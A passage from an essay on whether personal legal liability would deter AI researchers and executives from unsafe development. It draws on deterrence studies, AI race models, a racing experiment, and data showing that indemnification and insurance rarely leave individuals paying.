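In practice, people do not seem to give the likelihood and severity of punishment equal weight. In the literature that Tyler (2025) summarises, likelihood influences behaviour most, followed by speed and then severity. Durlauf and Nagin likewise find very substantial evidence that certainty deters, but little evidence that harsher punishment has a strong effect. In a chapter described in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*, Nagin argues more specifically that the chance of getting caught deters people more than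 the legal consequence that follows. One possible reason is that being caught brings shame and the disapproval of friends and colleagues, whatever the sentence.

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary crime, and Durlauf and Nagin give the police the central role. AI laboratories have no equivalent of police patrols. Executives may also plan further ahead than most offenders, so a long sentence could influence them more. But an arrest alone would damage their reputations. We can't assume that the results carry over unchanged, but they are a good reason to doubt that a severe maximum sentence will do much if prosecutions are rare.

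Punishing the invented researcher only after an accident would not deter her, even if a court were sure to hold her responsible. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident, her expected penalty would be 1 per cent of $2 million, or $20,000, far less than the $200,000 she gains by skipping the test. The state would do much better to punish the skipped test. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of discovering it and she then lost her $2 million, her expected penalty would be $400,000, twice her gain. At that rate of discovery, any fine above $1 million would deter her. The case against John Park, the food executive, was similar because prosecutors had to prove that the warehouse was infested but not that anyone had fallen ill.

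Punishing researchers for skipping a test has a further advantage if they underestimate the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025), whose author works for an AI insurance company, argues that overconfidence is common in the young AI industry. A researcher who thinks the chance of an accident is 0.1 per cent, when it is really 1 per cent, will put her expected penalty for an accident at $400 instead of $4,000. But her optimism about the model does not affect the chance that an inspector notices a missing test.

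But someone has to decide which tests to require, and Shavell argues that safety regulation in general is only as good as the authority's ability to devise suitable rules. This seriously limits regulation in a field where, as Weil says, nobody yet knows which steps make a system safe. Acting quickly is also difficult. More than three years passed between the first inspection of Park's Baltimore warehouse and the Supreme Court's decision.

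### Effort moves to what can be measured

Inspectors can check only what leaves a trace. If they count completed tests, researchers have a reason to complete even pointless ones, which leaves less time to investigate a strange result.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines this problem for pay. It models a worker who divides her attention among several tasks. Much of the analysis assumes that the burden on her depends only on her total effort, so a larger reward for one task draws her attention away from the others. This does little harm if the employer can measure every task, but if it can measure only some, it may do best to pay a fixed wage and reward none of them. The paper's main example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In a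 worse case, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students test answers to improve her own performance rating.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can get round the problem by reducing the reward for whatever competes with the task it wants to encourage. This looks like the simplest remedy in the invented case, because a modest penalty would be enough without the $200,000 bonus. Another remedy they suggest is to group the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another. A laboratory could give the fixed series of tests to one group, and pay another a flat salary to look into anything odd, with no release deadline to meet.

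Their model is about contracts, but the concern also applies to criminal law. Liability for an actual accident is more vulnerable than it first seems, even though the accident is the harm everyone wants to avoid. Under negligence, a court has to judge how careful the researcher was, and it will rely heavily on records, which encourages defensive practice.

### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also make the behaviour it targets more common. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being at least ten minutes late.

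Lateness at those six centres roughly doubled, from an average of 8 cases a week to about 16, while it barely changed at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, their parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late picking up their children too often, and that a centre might have excluded their child. Once it announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst they could expect. Another common reading is that the fine turned an obligation to the teacher into a service that parents could buy.

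Other researchers have found the opposite effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents in January 2013, and that the monthly average fell from 159 cases of lateness to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and stressed the inconvenience to staff. It charged more for longer delays and to parents with higher incomes, and as a last resort it could exclude a child. The fine covered all 32 of the town's centres, so there was no comparison group, and it is hard to tell which feature mattered most. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price*, described a similar situation in online surveys and also found that a fine reduced the lateness people expected. However, their respondents were answering about an imagined day-care centre, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini recorded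 how often real parents were late.

The Haifa result is therefore better evidence against small, fixed fines than against punishment in general. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves say that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. A company could easily treat a fine like Park's $50 on each count as a cost of business, but an executive can hardly think of prison or the loss of a career that way. But a law that announced a low maximum fine for skipping a required test might do harm if managers had previously feared something worse.

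### Useful work and shared blame

Large penalties can make researchers too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the possibility of legal mistakes weakens the case for punishing employees. A careful researcher who fears that a court will wrongly find her negligent may run tests that are not worth their cost, or avoid a valuable project. The effect is stronger if she dislikes risk, as most people presumably do when they could go to prison. Some of the work she gives up might be safety research, because studying dangerous behaviour in a model can require producing it first.

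A clear standard would reduce this fear because she would know what protected her. But for frontier AI, a standard clear enough to reassure her might leave out the precautions that matter most. The state could limit the harshest sanctions to plain failures, such as skipping a test that the company's own rules required. This would frighten fewer careful people, though many poor decisions would escape those sanctions.

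Blame is also difficult to assign in a large team. Suppose ten people contributed to the decision to skip the test, and a court that punishes one of them is equally likely to choose any of the ten. Each person's chance of being punished falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and the expected penalty from $4,000 to $400. Polinsky and Shavell count this as a reason for public sanctions, because employees who expect to escape blame inside the firm need a larger threat to make them careful. This argument is not entirely convincing, since a prosecutor outside the company will often find it even harder to work out who did what.

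Holmstrom and Milgrom find, in their model, that an employer should make just one person responsible for each task. A law could similarly require a laboratory to name, before each release, the person who certifies that the tests are complete. If something went wrong, investigators could then establish who was responsible much more easily. That person would need the power to stop the release. Otherwise, the company could have a junior employee sign while the same people as before made the real decision.

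## Does a personal penalty still deter when a rival is racing?

The researcher tempted to skip a test stood to gain a fixed $200,000, so the penalty needed to deter her was easy to calculate. In a race, the gain depends on what the rivals do. A laboratory may win comfortably by skipping a test if its rivals are careful, but may have to skip it just to keep up if they are careless. Economists analyse such situations as games and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

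### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Precautions therefore make a team less likely to win but increase the expected value of winning.

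Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, every team chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

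To see why, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives the formula.

If µ and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win riskier. Halving the enmity between two teams would make both completely safe.

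When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, so it is careful when far ahead and reckless when a rival is close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a similar pattern in a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but information can also increase the risk, presumably when they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

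In these models a team picks a safety level directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

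### Adding a penalty to the race

Armstrong and colleagues' teams face no punishment for a disaster, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the winning team also suffers a penalty *p* if its project ends in disaster. Balancing the gain and the loss as before gives

s = (p + µ(1 + p)/n) / (e + p)

With five teams, and µ and *e* still at 1, a penalty of 1 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.7, but a penalty of 1 is large. If success would be worth $50 million to the person in charge, he would have to lose a further $50 million after a disaster, or suffer something equally bad, such as years in prison. The penalty would have to be harsher still if he had a good chance of escaping blame.

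*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) explains why a company might need a penalty to avoid a disaster that would hurt it too. Suppose two companies could each deploy a system at a cost of $10 billion. The system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case whoever deployed it first takes the whole prize. If it is unsafe, both companies suffer equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whether a company or its rival goes first, so the catastrophe doesn't affect the company's choice between the two. It will go first if the prize is worth more than $11.1 billion ($10 billion divided by 0.9), whether the catastrophe would cost it $1 billion or $1 trillion.

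A penalty on whoever deployed the unsafe system doesn't cancel out, because the company that waited doesn't pay it. In this example, a $50 billion penalty raises the prize needed to tempt a company into deploying from $11.1 billion to $16.7 billion. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each company to make them wait as long as would be best for both. He accepts that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat.

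Tan wants companies to deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his formula, however, they lose it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If a company were certain to lose its $50 billion, the prize would have to exceed $66.7 billion to make deploying without a certificate worthwhile, so the formula understates how well his proposal would work. The same reasoning favoured punishing the researcher for skipping the test instead of waiting for an accident.

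The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally risky system if the company waits. If waiting would lead the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium of the main kind the paper studies. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

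Fudenberg and Koh note that holding back would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of the losses to society. Personal liability is one way to make the people who run a firm bear some of those losses. But a modest penalty might leave the firms in the middle range, where both could keep racing simply because each expected the other to.

These models treat a company as a single player with a single payoff, so they miss an advantage of personal liability. A penalty on an individual can be far smaller than one on the company and still offset the temptation to race. An executive who owns 1 per cent of the company receives only about 1 per cent of the prize, so a $500 million penalty on him would weigh as heavily against his share as a $50 billion penalty on the company would against the whole prize. This assumes that he makes the decision and nobody reimburses him.

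Researchers may also be tempted to race for reasons other than money. Tan describes a "saviour premium", an extra reason to go first for someone who believes his rival's system would be more dangerous than his own. The worse the possible catastrophe, the more reason he has to hurry. A penalty would still give him a reason not to, but he might accept it to prevent something worse.

### An experiment with paired racers

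Models show how perfectly calculating players would behave, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and included 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

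In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned the number of units shown in this table, each worth two pence.

| Participant's earnings in a round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

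The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, there was a 20 per cent chance after each round that it would end, which makes nine rounds on average, although the instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each.

Choosing Unsafe put a participant's own earnings at risk. If she won or tied, she could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A participant who finished behind kept her earnings from the rounds, however often she had chosen Unsafe.

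Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no clear difference. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time on average in the 60 per cent version and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent version. The study was too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points, but a large one is unlikely. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, did not predict how safely they played either.

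The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, after participants' behaviour had departed from the original model. Participants in this version chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, significantly more than in either of the other versions, though only just (p = 0.049 in each comparison). But 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics. There is therefore some evidence that a substantial penalty deters more than a very small one, but none that raising it further helps.

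### What the participants stood to earn

The result is surprising because the maximum risk made a big difference to the payoffs. The payoffs are easiest to see for players who follow a simple rule through a nine-round race.

Two players who always choose Safe tie, so each earns half the prize and one unit a round, or 50 + 9 = 59. A player who always chooses Unsafe against an always-safe rival wins the prize and 2.4 units a round, a total of 121.6, but keeps it only if she avoids a setback. With a maximum risk of *r*, her expected earnings are 121.6 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 59 as long as *r* is below about 51 per cent.

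Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who always chooses Safe loses the race and earns 0.6 units a round, or 5.4 in all. If she always chooses Unsafe as well, they tie, and she expects to earn (50 + 18) × (1 − *r*). This is more than 5.4 until *r* reaches about 92 per cent. Even in the harshest version of the game, *r* was slightly below that level, so she could still expect to earn more by always choosing Unsafe.

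But she can also choose Safe in the first round and then copy whatever her rival did in the round before. Against an always-unsafe rival, she earns 0.6 in the first round and 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 16.6. She finishes half a step behind, so she wins no prize but also can't suffer a setback. Always choosing Unsafe is no longer better than this strategy once the maximum risk reaches about 76 per cent.

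| Expected earnings over nine rounds | Rival always chooses Safe | Rival always chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Safe first, then copy the rival | 59 | 16.6 |
| Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The copying strategy is not safe. Against an unsafe rival, the copier chooses Unsafe in eight rounds out of nine, and avoids the setback only because she loses. She gives up the prize because of the threat of a setback, but her development is almost as dangerous as before. Ideally, a real liability rule would depend on what a laboratory did or what harm it caused, not on whether it won.

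The rival's effect is clearest in the 60 per cent version, where the penalty deters a player only if she expects her rival to be safe. In that case she does better by being safe too (59 against 48.6). If she expects the rival to be unsafe, she earns more from constant risk than from either alternative in the table.

In the 90 per cent version, each player would expect about 14 pence from the race if both always chose Unsafe, and £1.18 if both always chose Safe. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Some may have misjudged the odds, although everyone had to pass a comprehension test, and others may have been sure that their rivals would take the risk. Taking a small risk could also be profitable. Someone who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds against an always-safe rival would win by half a step, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. She would expect about 99 units,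 compared with 59 if she stayed safe throughout. If a penalty is proportional to the number of unsafe choices, making just one can still be worthwhile in a close race.

### Copying the rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that participants made after the first round. These analyses were exploratory, so their results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

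The clearest pattern was that people chose Unsafe more often if their rival had just done so. In a regression that includes both players' last moves and their positions in the race, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) after adjusting for the participant's first choice. The first figure multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.9, so someone who would otherwise choose it half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

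Part of this may be because some pairs played more recklessly than others throughout. In the preregistered regression, which allows for such differences, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057). Copying is a plausible explanation of the pattern, but the data don't establish how strong the copying is.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without the adjustment for the participant's first choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and her rival Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.170, so a bigger lead went with slightly more risk. Players who were behind after a safe round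 may well have taken more risk to catch up, but leaders who had been taking risks didn't generally become more cautious.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to laboratories. The participants were online recruits, not researchers, and played for a few pounds. Choosing Unsafe harmed nobody else, so the experiment cannot show how concern for victims would affect that choice. Participants could lose no more than they had earned in the race, whereas a real defendant could lose savings, a career or their liberty. Every participant also had a rival, so there was no comparison group to show how people would respond to the penalty without a rival.

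Most importantly, Fernández Domingos and Han did not test a liability rule. The setback in their game happened by chance, no court judged players' conduct, and no employer paid on their behalf. They list liability among the remedies for future experiments to try, along with monitoring and coordinated slowdowns. Language models can't easily replace human participants in those experiments. When Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had several models play the same game, the models often recalled the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs.

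### Penalties on every racer or only some

A law may reach some racers and miss others, such as those in another country. Suppose one participant in the experiment's game faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent and the other only 10 per cent. If the high-risk participant starts safe and then copies her rival, the rival does best by always choosing Unsafe, with expected earnings of about 107. She then gets 16.6, the most she can get with any of the simple rules. Both are unsafe for almost the whole race, and the penalty mainly affects who wins.

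Two copiers who both faced the 90 per cent maximum would choose Safe in every round and earn 59 each. Fernández Domingos and Han find that this pairing is the only equilibrium among the four rules they consider (the three in the table and a copier that starts with Unsafe). Each player can be careful without losing out because the other has the same reason to be careful.

Penalties that apply to only some teams look more promising in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With two teams, and µ and *e* at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there is no penalty. A penalty of 1 on both makes them completely safe. If the penalty applies to only one, recalculating the equilibrium gives a safety level of about 0.92 for that team and 0.76 for its exempt rival, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 18 per cent. Because the penalised team has slowed down, the exempt team can take more care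 and still be the likely winner. The penalised team's chance of winning falls from 50 to about 36 per cent.

The two answers differ because the exempt racer uses its advantage differently in each case. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a winner whose project ends in disaster gets nothing, so a team that is comfortably ahead will give up some of its lead to be safer. In the experiment, an exempt player has at most a 10 per cent chance of a setback and earns more in every unsafe round, so she has no reason to slow down. A frontier developer that fears an accident for its own reasons might behave like the exempt team in the model. One that expects other people to bear most of the harm would probably just take the lead. Participants in the experiment who were ahead after an unsafe choice showed no sign of becoming more careful.

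*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists conditions that help companies cooperate on safety. Two are that a company loses little by being careful when others aren't, and that it gains little by being careless when others are careful. A penalty on every racer makes carelessness less profitable for all of them. If it applies only to some, the exempt racers still gain as much from carelessness, and the careful ones remain as exposed as before. Executives who face the penalty could reasonably complain that they are being punished for the pressure that exempt rivals put on them. A severe penalty might also drive them out of the race. In models of such races, fewer racers usually means less danger, but that benefit may not hold if the most careful racers are the ones who leave.

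A law that applies to every competitor can still work like one that applies to only some of them if some can hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can develop capabilities in secret before deploying them, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An executive who trusts that the law will be enforced against his rivals can accept a two-week delay for another round of tests. If he suspects that they are training in secret and will never be punished for it, his own liability still makes waiting more attractive, but it doesn't reassure him about them.

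## How often does the individual actually pay?

The executive in the racing models slows down because he would have to pay a penalty. If his employer or an insurer pays it for him, most of that reason disappears. Legal scholars have counted how often company directors, doctors and police officers pay personally, and found that it is very rare in all three groups.

### Directors, doctors and police officers

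In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) looked for every case in which an outside director of an American public company (a board member who does not help manage it) had paid damages or legal costs out of his own pocket. In *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments*, Zeiler, Silver and colleagues (2007) used reports that insurers had to file with the Texas Department of Insurance. In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) asked police agencies how much they and their officers had each paid in civil rights cases.

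| | Outside directors | Texas physicians | Police officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1980–2005 | 1990–2003 | 2006–2011 |
| Cases examined | All that an extensive search could find | 9,525 claims that ended in a payment | About 9,225 cases that ended in a payment, at 44 large agencies |
| Cases in which the individual paid | 13 | 62 (0.65%) | 37 to 39 (about 0.41%) |
| Individuals' share of the money | Unknown | About 0.5% | About 0.02% |

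No public record shows who pays when a company settles a lawsuit, so Black and colleagues telephoned insurers, brokers and senior partners at 91 law firms. Quite often, a payment that one lawyer remembered as personal had actually come from an insurer. Black and colleagues can't say what percentage of lawsuits the 13 cases represent, but it must be tiny, because investors filed 3,239 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

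The best-known of the 13 cases followed the collapse of WorldCom and Enron. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million of their own money, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million to investors, although there was no evidence that any of them had knowingly taken part in fraud. The pension fund leading the WorldCom case had insisted on personal payments to send a message to other boards. But such payments are hard to obtain. Ten of the 13 cases were about poor oversight, and in nine of those the company was insolvent and could not pay for its directors. Several companies also had too little insurance or none. Ramtek, a Silicon Valley computer graphics company, had none, and two of its directors together paid $300,000 plus legal fees. Going without insurance was apparently fairly common there in the 1980s among companies that hoped to seem less worth suing.

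The count leaves out executives, so it is limited evidence about the head of an AI laboratory. Executives are easier to sue successfully because they run the company and prepare its public statements. Black and colleagues mention Jerome Swartz, the founder and former chief executive of Symbol Technologies, who paid $4 million in a 2004 settlement. In another case, a former chief executive paid most of a $2 million contribution. Executives probably pay more often than outside directors, but Black and colleagues did not count how often.

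The figures for physicians leave out deductibles, the first part of a claim, which some policies require the doctor to pay. Doctors paid $11 million in deductibles on 280 claims. Including deductibles roughly doubles the amount doctors paid, but their share is still less than 1 per cent of the total, and they contributed to at most 3.6 per cent of claims. Of the 62 payments that were not deductibles, half were below about $54,000 and ten were $300,000 or more. The data also omit doctors who had no insurance.

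Schwartz's data have a different weakness. Only 44 of the 70 large agencies she approached gave her the information, and at least 19 of those relied on their staff's memory. But staff would probably remember an officer paying, because it is so unusual, and even if officers had paid ten times as often, the figure would only be about 4 per cent. In the 37 smaller agencies that answered, no officer had paid anything. Schwartz estimates that a New York officer has a 1 in 308 chance of contributing to a settlement in a twenty-year career. The median contribution in New York was $2,125.

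All three studies describe people backed by an employer or insurer. Lawyers have little reason to sue people who have neither, so those people may be rare in the data for that reason alone. Researchers at frontier developers have very rich employers, so in that respect they are more like the police officers than the directors of a bankrupt company.

### How someone else comes to pay

A manager's first protection is usually the company's promise to cover his costs. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company may indemnify a director who acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was serving its interests. The company can cover damages, settlements and legal costs, and can pay the lawyers during the case. Almost all public companies commit themselves to do this in their bylaws or in individual contracts. The invented chief executive, who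 read "under investigation" and released the model anyway, would probably qualify if his company had made him the same promise. He would lose the protection if he had consciously disregarded his responsibilities, but that is much harder to prove than carelessness.

Directors' and officers' insurance becomes important when the company is insolvent or refuses to pay. It also covers some damages that the company cannot legally reimburse. Black and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which 98 per cent of companies had bought cover with no deductible for individuals, so most of their directors and officers would have paid nothing themselves. Delaware also allows companies to insure ordinary employees, so a researcher could have similar protection.

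Insurers refuse to cover deliberate fraud, crimes and illegal profits. But under many policies the fraud exclusion applies only after a court has made a final ruling that there was fraud, which gives both sides a strong reason to settle. A defendant who settles keeps his cover. If the claimant instead proves deliberate fraud at trial, the insurer may no longer have to pay, and the claimant could then collect only from the defendant's own savings.

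Claimants also tend to settle for no more than the policy will pay. In Texas, 98.5 per cent of payments were at or below the limit of the doctor's main policy, and about 16 per cent were within 5 per cent of it. For policies of $250,000 or less, 35 per cent of payments were that close to the limit. Many patients with serious injuries evidently accepted the insurer's money and did not pursue the doctor's personal assets. Silver, Hyman and colleagues (2015) report in *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* that policy limits often capped what patients received even after a trial.

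Some claims never get that far because the company's charter, its founding document, excuses directors from paying for carelessness. Delaware began to allow such clauses after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which its Supreme Court ruled against directors who had sold their company without properly informing themselves. The case settled for $23.5 million, and the directors had $10 million of insurance. By the public account, the buyer paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Jerome Van Gorkom, the former chief executive, made the donation for several colleagues who would have struggled to afford it. Almost every public company in Delaware now has a clause that blocks claims for damages against directors unless they did something worse than carelessness. These clauses cover only what directors owe the company and its shareholders, so they would not stop the hospital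 from suing.

The pattern also holds outside the United States. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* compares several countries and concludes that directors rarely pay in any of them, although courts differ greatly in how readily they hold directors liable.

### Sanctions that stay with the person

An employer cannot serve an executive's prison sentence. It also cannot take on a disqualification (a ban on managing companies) or the loss of a professional licence on the executive's behalf. It could compensate the executive with higher pay beforehand or a consultancy afterwards, but the executive would still lose the years in prison or the career.

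Financial penalties are easier to pass on to an employer or insurer, although there are exceptions. Frank Walsh, an outside director of the conglomerate Tyco, concealed a $20 million fee for arranging a takeover, and an American court ordered him to give it back. Insurance does not normally cover the repayment of illegal profits. Taking back a banker's bonus can also make the individual bear the loss, provided that the bank does not make it up in the next year's pay.

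Whether a director personally pays a fine can depend on the offence. The *Model Business Corporation Act*, a template for state company laws, lets a company promise in its charter to indemnify directors for most liabilities, but not for intentional crimes. John Park's offence did not require intent, which made him easy to convict but would probably also allow a company with such a charter to reimburse a director for a similar fine.

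Governments sometimes try to ban reimbursement, but the bans can be easy to avoid. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, opposes reimbursing directors for damages when a company has misled people who bought its new shares. But almost every case settles, and the rule does not affect settlements because defendants routinely settle without admitting wrongdoing. Schwartz found that governments paid on behalf of police officers even when a statute or policy prohibited it, and even when they had sacked or prosecuted the officer. In several cases, government lawyers bargained the claim down by raising the possibility that the officer would have to pay, and then the government paid anyway. To make AI executives pay, a law would have to cover settlements and insurance as well as court judgments, and someone would have to enforce it against the company.

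### Can an insurer supply the missing incentive?

Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people have less reason to take care once somebody else bears the cost of an accident. But it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent accidents. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks when the insurer's efforts more than make up for the policyholder's reduced care. He says the company did not fund the research, but he recommends compulsory insurance, which could benefit his industry.

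The first step in his framework is to ask how badly people would behave without insurance. If they already take proper care, insurance can only make them more careless. If they cannot pay for the harm they cause, are racing a rival, or are overconfident, an insurer has more to correct. The second step is to ask whether the insurer will correct anything. It can charge more for dangerous work, inspect it, refuse to cover it, or leave part of the loss with the policyholder. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. All this costs money, and how much an insurer does depends on the risk, the policyholder, the kind of insurer and the competition it faces.

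In the earlier example of a skipped test, a developer able to pay for the whole $1 billion accident had an expected loss of $2 million. For a small developer with assets of $100 million, the expected loss is a tenth of that, or $200,000. If an insurer covers the whole $1 billion, it takes on the full $2 million expected loss. An insurer that notices the missing test can add $2 million to the premium, which gives the small developer ten times as much financial reason to run the test as it had without insurance. If the insurer doesn't notice, the premium stays the same and the developer no longer bears even the $200,000 expected loss.

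The small developer would be unlikely to buy that policy voluntarily, because $900 million of the cover would go to victims it could never have paid. Trout thinks governments would have to require it. He wants one specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers it covers, to insure a few major laboratories against catastrophes only. He would not let a laboratory meet the requirement with a captive, an insurance company that it alone owns. He sees less need for insurers where accidents are small or hurt a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The hypothetical hospital could not do that, because it had not bought anything from the laboratory.

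Other scholars also expect insurers to do some of regulators' work. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of a 2012 paper by Ben-Shahar and Logue, argues that government regulators generally have no better information than anyone else and do not earn more by performing well. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers influence behaviour, including pricing, contract terms and advice on preventing losses.

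Sceptics accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard but doubt that they achieve much more. Trout cites Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) for examples of insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, or failed to coordinate with each other. Some encouraged policyholders to protect themselves from lawsuits by ticking boxes or hiding information. This defensive practice would be especially harmful in a laboratory, because insurers need to see the unusual test results that a defence lawyer would prefer did not exist.

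Trout also lists a 2025 paper by Schwarcz and Wolff on the limits of liability and insurance as ways to regulate AI safety, which draws lessons from cybersecurity. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that cyber insurers who pay ransoms help hackers finance further attacks, which then increase demand for insurance. Liability insurance for AI would not create this cycle, because it would pay victims rather than attackers. But the broader worry remains that an insurer can profit in a dangerous industry as long as its premiums keep up with its losses.

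Both sides rely largely on case studies, as Trout acknowledges, and these show that insurers can succeed or fail, but not which is more common. His framework helps to sort the cases, but it does not show how an AI insurer would behave. Pricing would be a serious problem because an insurer of AI catastrophes would have to judge a laboratory's precautions with almost no record of claims, whereas car insurers learn from millions of accidents.

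Even a vigilant insurer might not influence the individual much, because the company pays the premium. If the premium rises after a reckless release, the chief executive loses money only through any shares he owns. Zeiler and colleagues conclude that insurers bear almost all of the financial threat of malpractice claims, and that it affects doctors, if at all, through the insurers' prices, monitoring and choice of whom to cover.

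Police settlements show how an employer can absorb the cost of liability without passing any pressure on to its employees. Minneapolis pays these settlements from a central fund, according to the LPE Project's *Who Should Pay for Police Misconduct*. The police department contributes to the fund, but the city gives it the money to do so and covers any excess. Between 2003 and 2019 the payments averaged $2.8 million a year, about 0.14 per cent of the city's 2020 budget. A large AI company could absorb the hospital's $30 million just as easily, unless its managers made the team responsible feel the loss.

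### Time, reputation and future work

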